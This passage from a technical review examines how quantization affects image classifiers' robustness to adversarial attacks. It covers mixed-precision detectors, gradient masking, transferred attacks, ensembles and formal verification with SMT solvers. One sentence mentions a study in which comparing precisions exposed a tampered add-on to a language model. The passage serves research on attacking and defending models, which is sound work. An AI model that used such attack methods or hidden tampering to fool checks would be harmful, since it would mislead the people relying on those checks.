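*Defensive Quantization* (2019) provides some evidence for the premise. It reports that image classifiers kept nearly all their accuracy on ordinary images until the rounding reached 4 bits, but on FGSM images, accuracy had already fallen by 25.3% for one classifier and 9.2% for another at 5 bits. The paper's explanation is that a small change in the input grows as it passes through the layers, and that rounding adds to the growth once the change is large enough. However, lower accuracy doesn't guarantee that the two precisions will disagree,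 because both may give the same wrong answer.

In the same year as IBM's filing, *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) tested a closely related filter. It used five networks, one at full precision and four with weights and activations at 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits. The filter answered only if at least four networks chose the same class on CIFAR-10, or all five on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

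The filter rejected 13% of ordinary images from each dataset. The table compares this with its performance on adversarial images made to fool the full-precision network. The basic iterative method (BIM) applies FGSM repeatedly, and SPSA estimates useful changes to an image from the network's outputs, without using its gradients. The percentages are calculated from the shares of images that the filter accepted and attacks that it stopped.

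| Images | Rejected, CIFAR-10 | Answered wrongly, CIFAR-10 | Rejected, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13% | 9% | 13% |
| BIM | 35% | 56% | 80% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 46% | 40% | 85% |
| SPSA | 32% | 59% | 78% |

The filter rejected most of the attacks on SVHN, but on CIFAR-10 it missed more than half of them and rejected about one in eight ordinary images. That is a poor result for a detector that runs five networks. Feature squeezing did better on CIFAR-10 with fewer false alarms, although it was tested with different classifiers and attacks.

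One reason for the difference may be that the two methods act on different things. Rounding or smoothing an image can remove the attacker's changes, even when these have made the network very confident in a wrong answer. Rounding the network leaves those changes in place and moves the decision boundary, which may not change the answer if the image is well past it. *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) shows an imperceptibly altered CIFAR-10 image that fooled both a full-precision classifier and its quantized version. If both networks give the same wrong class, comparing their answers can't reveal the attack.

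### Attacks and ordinary mistakes look similar

Bernhard and colleagues also measured how often the four low-precision networks shared the full-precision network's success or failure on an image.

| Images | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, classified correctly | 75% | 90% |
| Ordinary, misclassified | 39% | 46% |
| FGSM, attack succeeded | 31% | 33% |
| FGSM, attack failed | 88% | 89% |

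Disagreement was high for successful attacks, but also for ordinary images that the full-precision network got wrong. The filter therefore partly detects ordinary errors, like the second copy that Khan and T used with language models. That is acceptable if the aim is to reject doubtful images for any reason, but a problem if an alarm is supposed to identify an attacker.

It is also unclear how much of the networks' disagreement comes from precision. Bernhard and colleagues trained the low-precision networks with the rounding in place, so the five networks differ in what they learned as well as in their bit widths. Comparing the filter with one built from five separately trained full-precision networks, or from noisy copies of one network, would show whether using different precisions improves detection.

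A detector may not need to compare two precisions. Sterneck, Moitra and Panda (2021), in *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks*, measured how much an attack changes the activations in each layer of a classifier, then trained a small detector on the activations of a layer that changes strongly. The detector stayed accurate even when they quantized the system to 1 bit, so an attack can remain detectable from a single network's activations after quantization.

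Comparing precisions can also help to check a model instead of an input. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) reports that comparing margins before and after 4-bit rounding exposed a tampered add-on that full-precision tests had missed.

### What a test against an informed attacker would have to show

The main objection to all these detectors is that an attacker who knows about the comparison can look for inputs that fool the network without causing a disagreement. Bernhard and colleagues call their own filter useless against an attacker who knows how the target device implements the model. Xu and colleagues say that feature squeezing is "not immune" to attackers who adapt. Sterneck and colleagues note that several earlier detectors failed once researchers designed attacks specifically for them.

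Encrypting the low-precision networks, as Chen and colleagues propose, may make such an attack harder, but the protection then depends on keeping the formats and weights secret. A convincing test would measure how well the detector works when the attacker has both networks, the difference measure and the threshold.

The most useful result would be the share of all attack attempts that fool the classifier and avoid the alarm, given a stated limit on how much the attacker may change the image. Koo and colleagues report this share, but for attacks not designed to evade the detector. The results should also include how many ordinary images the detector rejects, since a detector that rejects everything would stop every attack.

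A low success rate would still not be enough if the attacks failed only because rounding removed the gradients they needed. The test would therefore need to include attacks that don't rely on gradients, and to check that attacks succeed more often when larger changes to the image are allowed. Finally, the second precision should detect more attacks than the original network's margin does at the same false-alarm rate, because an image just across a boundary already has a small margin, and reading that margin takes no extra computation.

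## Adversarial attacks on low-precision networks

In 2017, image classifiers with 1-bit weights and activations seemed to resist attacks that fooled ordinary networks. Later tests showed that much of this resistance came from gradient masking, and that other attacks still fooled the same networks.

Researchers usually measure robustness by altering test images to fool the network and counting how many it still classifies correctly. This accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the network's true robustness, because a better attack might fool it on more images. A high figure can mean either that the network is robust or that the attack was weak. Establishing a lower limit requires a formal proof.

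### Why rounding can disable an attack

Attacks such as FGSM use how the network's error changes when a pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. Rounding makes activations change in jumps instead of smoothly. On a grid with a step of 0.25, activations of 0.30 and 0.31 both round to 0.25, so the slope between them is zero. Activations of 0.37 and 0.38 round to 0.25 and 0.50, which gives a slope of 0.25 / 0.01 = 25. The exact slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist. An attack that follows this slope has no direction to move in, even if a slightly larger change to the image would push the activation over a jump and change the answer.

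Rounding only the weights doesn't cause this problem, because the weights are constant during an attack and the output still varies smoothly with the image. If rounding moves a weight from 0.12 to 0.10, the slope changes from 0.12 to 0.10, and the attacker can still follow it.

Attackers can also work around rounded activations by using the straight-through estimator from quantization-aware training, which approximates the slope of the rounding step as 1. Alternatively, they can make adversarial examples on a different network and try them on the target, which is called a transfer attack.

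A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the target network, including its weights. A black-box attack uses only the target's outputs or relies on another network. White-box attacks should do more damage because the attacker knows more, so if a black-box attack does more damage, the target's gradients are probably masked.

### Binary networks that looked robust

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, ran both kinds of attack on classifiers of handwritten digits. Their binary networks had weights and activations of +1 or −1 in the hidden layers and a full-precision first layer. Some of the networks also had a small learned scaling factor that shrank the activations again.

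The table shows accuracy for the largest networks tested. FGSM changed each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range. For the black-box test, the attacker trained a small substitute network on 150 images and altered versions of them, using the target network's predictions as labels.

| Network | Unaltered digits | White-box FGSM | FGSM examples from the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 98.9% | 17% | 73% |
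| Binary, unscaled | 97.7% | 78% | 39% |
| Binary, scaled | 98.8% | 16% | 54% |

The unscaled binary network looked by far the most robust under the white-box attack but was the least robust against examples from the substitute. An attacker with full access did worse than one with a crude imitation of the network, which indicates gradient masking. The scaled network also had 1-bit weights and activations but no advantage under white-box FGSM, so low precision alone can't explain the 78%.

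Galloway and colleagues trace the gradient masking to the size of the output scores, which were about four times as large in an unscaled binary network as in the others. If there are two classes and the right one leads by 3, its probability is 95%, and the slope of that probability is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. If the lead is four times as large, the predicted class is the same, but the slope is only about 0.000006, so the gradient almost disappears. An attacker who suspects this can divide the scores by a constant before calculating the gradient.

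After 100 steps of a stronger attack, Carlini–Wagner, nearly all the full-precision networks had an accuracy of zero, while the largest unscaled binary network still had 22%. The attack had to produce a specific wrong answer each time, which is harder than producing any wrong answer at all, so these figures probably overstate the networks' robustness.

Galloway and colleagues had more success with random rounding. Each time the network ran, the program drew new values of +1 or −1 for the weights of one layer. The smallest network of this kind had an accuracy of 71% after 100 attack steps, but this fell to 38% after 1,000. Each step uses the gradient of a slightly different network, so the steps partly cancel out. An attacker could reduce this effect by averaging the gradient over many draws. *Defensive Quantization* therefore counts random rounding as another source of false security.

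Comparing white-box and black-box attacks also exposed a flaw in a later defence, which applies the S-shaped tanh function before rounding the activations. *Defensive Quantization* reproduced this defence at 2 bits on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, which trains a network on correctly labelled adversarial examples. The tanh network had 71.0% accuracy under a white-box attack and 61.6% under a black-box one, while a full-precision network with the same kind of training had 50.5% and 65.6%. A third network with 2-bit activations but no tanh had 48.9% and 59.4%, so the apparent gain came from the tanh function, and rounding slightly reduced robustness.

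### One network, five attacks

Bernhard and colleagues first attacked their low-precision networks directly, then used them in the filter described in the previous section. They trained some networks with only the weights rounded and others with both weights and activations rounded. The table gives accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Full precision | 1-bit weights only | 1-bit weights and activations | 2-bit weights and activations |
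|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12% | 11% | 66% | 19% |
| BIM | 7% | 7% | 66% | 6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 3% | 5% | 11% | 6% |
| SPSA | 0% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| ZOO | 0% | 0% | 56% | 83% |

Rounding only the weights had almost no effect, even at 1 bit. With rounded activations, the result depended on the attack. The 2-bit network classified 83% of images correctly under ZOO and none under SPSA, although neither attack uses the network's gradients.

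ZOO estimates a slope by making one pixel slightly brighter, then slightly darker, and comparing the outputs. With rounded activations, both versions may give the same output, or one may cross a jump in the output and make the estimated slope enormous. SPSA changes many pixels at random and combines the results, which works better on a jagged function. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded because it used the straight-through estimator.

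The fully binary network might be slightly harder to fool. Successful Carlini–Wagner examples needed changes about a third larger than for the full-precision network. But the binary network classified only 79% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 89% at full precision. Bernhard and colleagues conclude that quantization offers very poor protection against an attacker who can access or query the network.

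### Attacks transferred between precisions

An attacker may have the full-precision version of a network but not the quantized version in a phone or sensor. Bernhard and colleagues found that FGSM, BIM and SPSA examples transferred poorly between networks with different bit widths. Only 9% of the FGSM examples that fooled the binary network also fooled all four of their other networks, compared with 31% to 37% for examples made on each of the others. Carlini–Wagner examples transferred better when the attacker required a more confident wrong answer, but they also changed the image more.

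They give two explanations for why attacks transfer poorly between the networks. Rounding may map the altered and unaltered activations to the same value, which cancels the attack, and the networks' gradients pointed in nearly unrelated directions. But part of the poor transfer may come from training the networks separately, as with the filter's disagreements.

In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) avoided this problem by rounding networks that were already trained. They tested classifiers with 16-bit or 8-bit weights and activations, designed for microcontrollers, the small, cheap chips in sensors and appliances. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy on examples made to fool the full-precision network. The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 3,072 pixel values.

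| Attack | Average size | Full precision | 16-bit copy | 8-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.08 | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner, smallest total change | 0.08 | 0.0% | 34.2% | 75.7% |
| AutoAttack | 0.17 | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner, smallest change to any pixel | 0.26 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% |
| Square Attack | 0.65 | 6.1% | 37.4% | 29.9% |

DeepFool and the first Carlini–Wagner attack search for the smallest change that moves an image across the decision boundary, so a slight shift in the boundary returns many of their images to the correct class. Square Attack adds random coloured squares and stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image, so its examples may also be close to the boundary even though the changes are large. AutoAttack combines four methods, and its examples fooled the low-precision copies almost as often as the original network.

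Rounding the image may explain much of the 8-bit copy's success against the smallest changes, because Costa and Pinto converted the altered images to 8 bits before giving them to this copy. A total change of 0.08 (L2 norm), spread evenly over 3,072 values, is about 0.0014 per value. If the image grid has 256 levels between 0 and 1, rounding would erase a change of that size because it is less than half a step, which is about 0.0020. AutoAttack's changes average about 0.0031 per value, so more of them would survive.

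The 8-bit copy appeared very robust when Costa and Pinto ran Square Attack directly on it, keeping an accuracy of 82.3%. Examples made with the same attack on the full-precision network reduced its accuracy to 29.9%, another case of an attack doing better without access to its target. The transferred AutoAttack examples reduced it to 9.8%.

Costa and Pinto also estimated gradients from small changes to the image. The share of gradient values that were exactly zero was 70% at full precision, 73% at 16 bits and 88% at 8 bits, which fits with masking. Their evidence that the gradients point in different directions is less convincing. They report a cosine similarity of 0.00 between the gradients of the full-precision network and its 16-bit copy, meaning they are at right angles. But a 16-bit grid has 65,536 values, so rounding changes the values very little. Examples made with the full-precision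 gradients also worked equally well on the 16-bit copy under projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated FGSM steps from a random starting point near the image. The zero similarity may therefore come from how they measured it.

### How rounding can enlarge a change

*Defensive Quantization* argues that rounding activations makes networks easier to attack, because rounding can enlarge a small change in an activation as well as erase it. On a grid with a step of 0.25, activations of 0.30 and 0.32 both round to 0.25, which erases the difference of 0.02, but 0.36 rounds to 0.25 and 0.38 rounds to 0.50, which enlarges the same difference to 0.25.

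Rounding activations to low precision can reduce or enlarge the change an attack causes, depending on how large that change already is. The researchers compared the activations of attacked and unattacked images after the first layer of a Wide ResNet, a common image classifier, with and without 3-bit rounding. Rounding reduced the difference when the attack changed pixels by up to about 3 brightness levels out of 255, and increased it for larger attacks. Since changes grow from layer to layer, even a small one can become large enough for rounding to enlarge it. The paper calls this error amplification.

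The previous section's drops of 25.3 and 9.2 points at 5 bits are relative to the full-precision networks under the same attack, FGSM with changes of 8 levels. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results at each bit width for the network with the smaller drop. The last row is for networks trained with the paper's remedy.

| Images and training | Full precision | 5 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
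|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, ordinary training | 94.8% | 94.7% | 93.9% | 92.8% | 84.9% | 42.0% |
| FGSM, ordinary training | 39.3% | 30.2% | 19.0% | 14.1% | 8.5% | 9.0% |
| FGSM, with the remedy | 49.1% | 51.8% | 49.8% | 51.3% | 50.4% | 51.3% |

The remedy limits how much each layer can enlarge a change in its input. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the layer can multiply the distance between two inputs. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so twenty layers with a constant of 1.2 could enlarge a change by a factor of up to 1.2²⁰, or about 38. If every layer's constant is 1 or less, the change can't grow.

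For a layer with weight matrix W, the training adds a penalty to the usual loss:

penalty = (β / 2) × ‖WᵀW − I‖²

Here I is the identity matrix, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when WᵀW equals I, in which case multiplying by W preserves distances. The researchers apply the penalty to every weight matrix.

Most of the gain in the table comes from this penalty rather than the rounding. The penalty raised the full-precision network's accuracy under FGSM by 9.8 points, and rounding then added at most 2.7. The results were much worse against PGD. With changes of up to 8 levels, accuracy was 1% for the ordinary full-precision network and 4% for a 1-bit network with the penalty. Combining the penalty and rounding with adversarial training was more useful, raising accuracy under PGD to 50% from 43% in one case and 44% in another.

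Error amplification might also worsen the effects of ordinary image damage, such as noise or blur, but random changes are much less harmful than those chosen by an attacker. Random noise of up to 8 levels reduced the ordinary full-precision network's accuracy only from 94.8% to 91%. At 16 levels, its accuracy was 77%, compared with 84% for the 1-bit network with the penalty. The penalty also changed the training, so this comparison doesn't show how rounding affects resistance to noise. Hu and colleagues found more flips on corrupted images, but this doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy.

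### The geometric argument for low precision

Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021) argue in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks* that lower-precision weights should leave images further from the decision boundary. Their model divides the input space into equal regions, and the weights' precision limits how small these regions can be.

In two dimensions, the regions are triangles. In an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, a random point is on average about 0.10 from the nearest side. Halving the sides halves this distance to 0.05. For n input values and q-bit weights, Gorsline and colleagues set the side length to √n / 2^q and obtain:

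average distance ≈ 1 / (2^(q + 1/2) × n^(3/2))

Each additional bit halves the distance, so under this model the boundary is 16 times as far away with 4-bit weights as with 8-bit ones.

The model's weak point is its assumption that a network divides the input space as finely as its weights allow, which a classifier with ten classes doesn't need to do. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and 8-bit weights, the formula gives an average distance of about 0.0000001, but the networks in the paper's experiments withstood far larger changes. Gorsline and colleagues describe their model as a worst case. It also doesn't directly apply to post-training quantization, because slightly changing a trained network's weights doesn't force its regions to merge into larger ones.

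Gorsline and colleagues trained small networks with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, rounding the weights during training. On MNIST, more bits improved accuracy when FGSM changed each pixel by less than about 1% of the brightness range. Above this critical attack strength, fewer bits gave higher accuracy, and 1-bit weights did best. The researchers suggest that higher-precision weights allow tighter decision boundaries, which help to separate similar digits but let smaller changes to an image cause errors.

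They tried only the FGSM attack, so gradient masking could account for some of the advantage. They mention this possibility for one type of network. Their 1-bit weights, like those in the unscaled networks of Galloway and colleagues, may also have produced very large scores.

Costa and Pinto agree that lower precision moves the decision boundary further from the inputs. Some of their evidence comes from the Boundary Attack, which starts with a misclassified image and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. On CIFAR-10, the average difference between the final image and the original was 0.19 at full precision, 0.21 at 16 bits and 1.38 at 8 bits, with similar success rates.

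Their transfer results contradict this explanation. AutoAttack examples with an average size of only 0.17 fooled the 8-bit copy on most images, so its boundary must usually be about that close. The Boundary Attack probably needed changes of 1.38 because it failed to find the nearest crossing. Their other reason is that DeepFool examples fooled the copies less often than they fooled the original. But those examples were tailored to the original's boundary, so moving the boundary in either direction would stop some of them from working. Making DeepFool examples for each copy would be a fairer test, though the quantization format made it impossible to calculate exact gradients.

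### Why the studies disagree

In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2024) tried to explain the conflicting results by testing one small classifier, ResNet-20, with many combinations of training and rounding. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy on unaltered images, and then accuracy under PGD with changes of up to 8 levels. All the 4-bit and 8-bit networks round both weights and activations.

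| Original training | Rounding | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | After training | 92.2% / 0.0% | 92.0% / 0.0% | 87.9% / 0.0% |
| Adversarial | After training | 77.1% / 46.4% | 77.0% / 46.6% | 76.2% / 47.8% |
| Adversarial | During further ordinary training | 90.9% / 0.0% | 90.5% / 0.0% | 89.0% / 0.1% |
| Adversarial | During further adversarial training | 77.5% / 46.3% | 77.4% / 47.4% | 76.2% / 48.5% |

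Adversarial training affected accuracy under this attack far more than bit width did. Without it, accuracy was at or near zero at every precision. With it, accuracy stayed near 47%, and rounding to 4 bits changed that by one or two points. The paper says that rounding a robust network after training makes it less robust as the bits decrease, but its reported accuracy rises slightly. These differences are too small to establish a trend in either direction.

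Further training on ordinary images removed the robustness that adversarial training had provided. The full-precision network lost it too, so the cause was the further training rather than the rounding. Quantization-aware training of a robust network should therefore include continued adversarial training.

A large enough binary network can also become robust through adversarial training. Galloway and colleagues trained scaled binary networks on PGD examples and tested them with the same strong FGSM attack on MNIST. With 256 filters in the first layer, the binary network had 85.6% accuracy and the full-precision one 85%. With only 64 filters, the binary network had 67% and the full-precision one 80%. The binary networks probably need more units to make up for the information each weight loses.

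With ordinary training, however, Li and colleagues found that networks with fewer bits did better against a weak attack, in which PGD changed pixels by only 1 level. Rounding the activations to 2 bits raised accuracy by 33.5 points, and rounding the weights to 2 bits raised it by 7.3. Rounding activations can erase small changes, as the example with 0.30 and 0.32 shows, so part of this gain may be real.

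Gradient masking could account for the rest. Li and colleagues used AutoAttack as a check and called it a black-box attack, but three of its four methods use gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, did badly when Costa and Pinto used it directly on their 8-bit copy. Examples transferred from a full-precision network would have been a better check.

These results explain much of the disagreement. Gorsline and colleagues found low-precision networks more robust, but they used a single attack that masking can defeat. *Defensive Quantization* found them less robust under FGSM at a strength of 8 levels. At that strength, rounding enlarges the changes, but some images are still classified correctly. PGD at the same strength fools ordinary networks on almost every image, which leaves almost no robustness to compare.

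### Ensembles of mixed precision

If attacks transfer poorly between precisions, it might be harder to fool several networks with different bit widths at once. The detectors in the previous section reject an image when such networks disagree. *EMPIR* (Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran, 2020) instead lets the networks vote on the answer. Each ensemble has one full-precision network and two networks with weights and activations of at most 4 bits, so the low-precision networks can outvote the full-precision one. The two low-precision networks add less than 25% to the computation and memory.

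On CIFAR-10, the ensemble raised average accuracy under attack from 11.6% to 26.8% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 74.5% to 72.6%. The average conceals large differences between the attacks:

| Network | Carlini–Wagner | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 13.4% | 10.3% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Ensemble | 48.5% | 20.5% | 24.6% | 13.6% |

An attacker can choose the attack that works best, so the lowest figure in each row matters more than the average. The lowest figure rose from 10.3% to 13.6%, a gain of 3.3 points instead of 15.2. It also rose from 9.9% to 11.8% on ImageNet and from 0.8% to 17.5% on MNIST.

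The attacks also seem to have been weak. PGD left the undefended network with 10.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even though it could change each pixel by 10% of the brightness range. Li and colleagues reduced the accuracy of undefended networks to zero with a limit about a third as large.

Attacking the ensemble is harder because a vote has no gradient. Sen and colleagues averaged the gradients of the networks that voted for the winning class, so their attacks ignored any network in the minority. None of the four attacks they tested was gradient-free or transferred from another model. The ensemble's gains in robustness therefore remain unconfirmed, and the large gain against the Carlini–Wagner attack could be due to gradient masking.

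Sen and colleagues report that mixed-precision ensembles were more robust than full-precision ones, but the benefit may not all come from mixing precisions. They used different initial weights so that the networks would make different mistakes, which can help an ensemble at any precision. The comparison also depends on how well the attacks handled rounded activations.

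## Proving robustness at a given bit width

The attacks in the previous section can show that a network is easy to fool, but when they fail, a better attack might still succeed. A proof of robustness rules this out for one input at a time, by showing that no input within a stated distance of it changes the network's answer.

In symbols, a network f is robust at an image a if this holds for every image y:

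if |aᵢ − yᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then class(f(y)) = class(f(a))

Here ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. Even a tiny ε allows far more images than anyone could test. If each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit may change by one brightness level, every pixel can take at least two values, so there are at least 2^784 possible images, or about 10^236.

### A proof for one neuron

For a single neuron, one calculation covers every input in the region. The neuron from the first section has weights of −0.30, −0.07, 0.12 and 0.45 and outputs "yes" when its score exceeds 0.25. If each input may change by up to ε, the score can change by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 0.94ε. The input (1, −1, 1, 1) has a score of 0.34. With ε = 0.08, the score can't fall below 0.34 − 0.075 = 0.265, so the output stays "yes".

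This guarantee doesn't hold for the neuron's 4-bit copy. The copy's score for the same input is 0.30 and its absolute weights add up to 0.90, so the score can fall to 0.30 − 0.072 = 0.228, which changes the answer to "no". Rounding can also make the answer harder to change. In the earlier attack on this neuron, changing each input by 0.055 flipped only the full-precision version's answer.

Most verification tools treat a network's numbers as exact real numbers, but even 32-bit rounding can invalidate their results. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) cite work by Jia and Rinard, who fooled the 32-bit version of a network that a verifier had certified as robust in real arithmetic.

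### Turning the network into a formula

Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2019), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, developed a method that exactly models the integer arithmetic of the quantized network. The network stores each number v as the integer round(2^F × v), where F is the number of bits after the binary point. Each neuron multiplies its integer inputs by its integer weights, sums the products, divides by 2^F and drops the fraction. It then adds a constant and limits the result to a fixed range.

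Suppose F = 3, so the step size is 1/8. A weight of 0.3 is stored as 2 and an activation of 0.7 as 6. Their product is 12, and 12 / 8 = 1.5, which becomes 1 when the neuron drops the fraction. This represents 0.125, whereas the real product is 0.21. A proof has to use the device's rounding rule, because rounding 1.5 to the nearest integer would give 2.

Giacobbe and colleagues write these steps as a logical formula in which every number is a bit vector, a fixed-length row of bits. The formula combines three conditions:

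- the input lies within the allowed distance of the original image
- every neuron's value follows from the values in the layer before it
- the network gives a wrong answer.

An SMT solver then searches for values that make the formula true. Any values it finds are a working attack. If it proves that none exist, the network is robust at that image. The solver can also run out of time before doing either.

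The order of the additions greatly affects the running time. When the formula added the products one after another, only one of four solvers, Boolector, could finish the 6-bit checks, with a median time of 3 hours 25 minutes. Giacobbe and colleagues rewrote each sum by repeatedly splitting it into halves, which cut the median to 18 minutes and let Boolector handle up to 10 bits.

### How often real-number analysis was wrong

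The main experiment used a digit classifier with 890 neurons, including 784 input pixels. Giacobbe and colleagues trained it at full precision and rounded it to between 6 and 10 bits. They also checked the full-precision version in real arithmetic with Reluplex, an existing verifier. Pixels could change by one brightness level in the first 200 test digits and by two levels in the next 100. At least one check ran out of time on 56 digits, which leaves 244. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the published version.

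| Bits | Correct without an attack | Robust | Robust only in real arithmetic | Robust only after rounding | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 179 | 170 | 61 | 8 | 18 min |
| 7 | 224 | 211 | 16 | 4 | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 | 225 | 217 | 7 | 1 | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 | 230 | 223 | 1 | 1 | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 | 233 | 223 | 1 | 1 | 8 h 58 min |
| Full precision | 231 | 223 | | | almost none |

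At 6 bits, real-number analysis gave the wrong verdict for 69 digits (28%), including 61 that were robust only in real arithmetic. But a digit also counts as not robust if the network misclassifies it without any attack. The 6-bit network misclassified 65 digits, and an attack existed for only 9 others. So at least 52 of the 61 were ordinary mistakes that an accuracy test would have revealed. At 9 and 10 bits, real-number analysis was wrong for two digits (0.8%).

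The number of robust digits rose with bit width up to 9 bits, mainly because accuracy rose. Among the digits that each network classified correctly, an attack existed for between 3% and 6%, with no steady trend across bit widths.

Individual digits can lose robustness as the bit width increases. Some were robust at 7 bits but not at 9 or 10. The preprint also shows an altered digit that the 7-bit and 9-bit networks classified as a 5 and the 8-bit and full-precision ones as a 0. Rounding can cause such reversals. For example, 0.3125 becomes 0.5 with one bit after the binary point, 0.25 with two and 0.375 with three, so a neuron with a threshold of 0.3 would activate with one or three bits but not with two. A proof at one bit width therefore doesn't establish robustness at another, even a lower one.

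The solver also found attacks that a gradient-based search missed. Giacobbe and colleagues ran a repeated FGSM attack on the same digits. Assuming it succeeded on every digit that the network already misclassified, it missed 3 of the 9 other vulnerable digits at 6 bits, 4 of 13 at 7 bits and none of 10 at 10 bits. These numbers are small, but they show that a failed attack can make a low-precision network look more robust than it is.

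### Checking a predictor of students' grades

The same method can check properties other than robustness. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a small network on data from 1,000 students to predict mathematics scores between 0 and 100. The inputs included gender, parents' education and whether the student had taken a preparation course. They looked for the largest difference in predicted score between two students who differ only in gender.

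To find it, they put two copies of the network into one formula and had the solver search for such a pair whose predictions differed by more than β points. They raised β until no such pair existed. This method covers every combination of inputs, unlike an audit based on disagreements over a set of photographs.

| Bits | Average prediction error, published version | Largest gap, published version | Largest gap, preprint |
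|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.46 | 22 | 21 |
| 7 | 4.14 | 17 | 21 |
| 8 | 4.37 | 16 | 16 |
| 9 | 4.38 | 15 | 15 |
| 10 | 4.59 | 15 | 15 |

The largest gap grew as the bit width decreased, but the average error hardly changed, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown the effect. Most of the gap was already present at 10 bits. The gap may come partly from the training data, in which male students scored 5.1 points higher on average.

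The results don't show that rounding favours one gender. The largest gap is an extreme case, possibly for a combination of inputs that no real student has, and it would tend to grow even if rounding shifted the predictions at random. The results in the preprint and the published version also differ at 6 and 7 bits. The preprint describes training at 8 bits and the published version at 7 bits, and each reports only one network.

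### Whether an existing guarantee carries over

A developer who verified a network before rounding it may be unable to repeat the proof on the rounded version. Duncan, Komendantskaya and colleagues examined this case in *Relative Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, using the Deep Learning Verifier (DLV). This tool changes pixels in fixed steps and checks a set of altered images that covers the region within a given distance of the original. If the network classifies them all correctly, DLV certifies it as robust for that image, step size and distance.

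Duncan and colleagues certified full-precision classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, rounded them to 8 bits and ran the rounded copies on DLV's altered images. Between 98.63% and 99.69% of the certified images passed, depending on the dataset and settings. In one MNIST setting, 2,312 of 2,323 passed. Every failure involved a single altered image.

This is good evidence that 8-bit rounding usually preserves the answers on those images, but it doesn't prove the copies robust. DLV selected the images to cover the region for the original network, and the copy might give a different answer on other images in the region. In Giacobbe and colleagues' experiment, the solver considered every image in the region, and the 8-bit copy was robust for 216 (96.9%) of the 223 digits that were robust in real arithmetic. The networks and distances differ, so the results are only roughly comparable.

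### What the proofs cost

Giacobbe and colleagues used 8,009 hours of processor time to check 890-neuron networks on a few hundred digits. They also tried a convolutional network, which is better suited to images. It had 2,238 neurons and was 98.5% accurate at 6 bits. With a limit of 24 hours per digit, the solver finished 196 of 198 checks when pixels could change by one level and 161 of 195 when they could change by two. At 7 bits, most checks ran out of time.

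Rounding makes the search harder because it removes the straight lines that many verifiers rely on. In real arithmetic, a typical neuron outputs zero for negative scores and the score itself for positive ones. Verifiers can handle these two straight pieces with linear programming, which quickly solves systems of linear conditions. Rounding turns the sloping piece into a staircase, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible steps.

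Henzinger and colleagues sped up the search by first estimating the range of values each neuron can take within the region. A neuron that can never reach its upper limit, for example, doesn't need that limit in the formula. They tested a 6-bit digit classifier with 52,650 parameters, where ε is the attack radius:

| ε | Digits decided, earlier method | Digits decided, improved method |
|---|---|---|
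| 1 | 92.9% | 100% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 74.0% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 55.7% |

The median time for the checks that finished fell by a factor of more than 500, but nearly half of the digits remained undecided at the largest radius. The classifier is also small; GPT-3 has over three million times as many parameters.

Henzinger and colleagues also argued that verifying quantized networks is fundamentally harder than verifying networks in real arithmetic. The real-arithmetic problem is NP-complete, so a computer can quickly check a proposed attack, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. They proved that a version of the quantized problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are harder than NP-complete problems.

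*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that this result applies only when the property refers to individual bits and the problem consists of an unrounded network with the bit width given as a separate number. A width of one million takes only seven digits to write, but every number in the network then has a million bits, so an attack can be vastly longer than the problem's description. If either condition is missing, the problem is NP-complete. Ordinary robustness checks need only linear conditions on the inputs and outputs, so in the worst case they are no harder for quantized networks than for real-number ones, although the staircase can still make typical checks much slower.

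### Bounding the difference between a network and its copy

One can also prove a limit on how much quantization changes any of the network's scores within a region. A real-number proof for the original network then also covers the quantized copy if it establishes that the answer's score exceeds every other score by more than twice that limit throughout the region.

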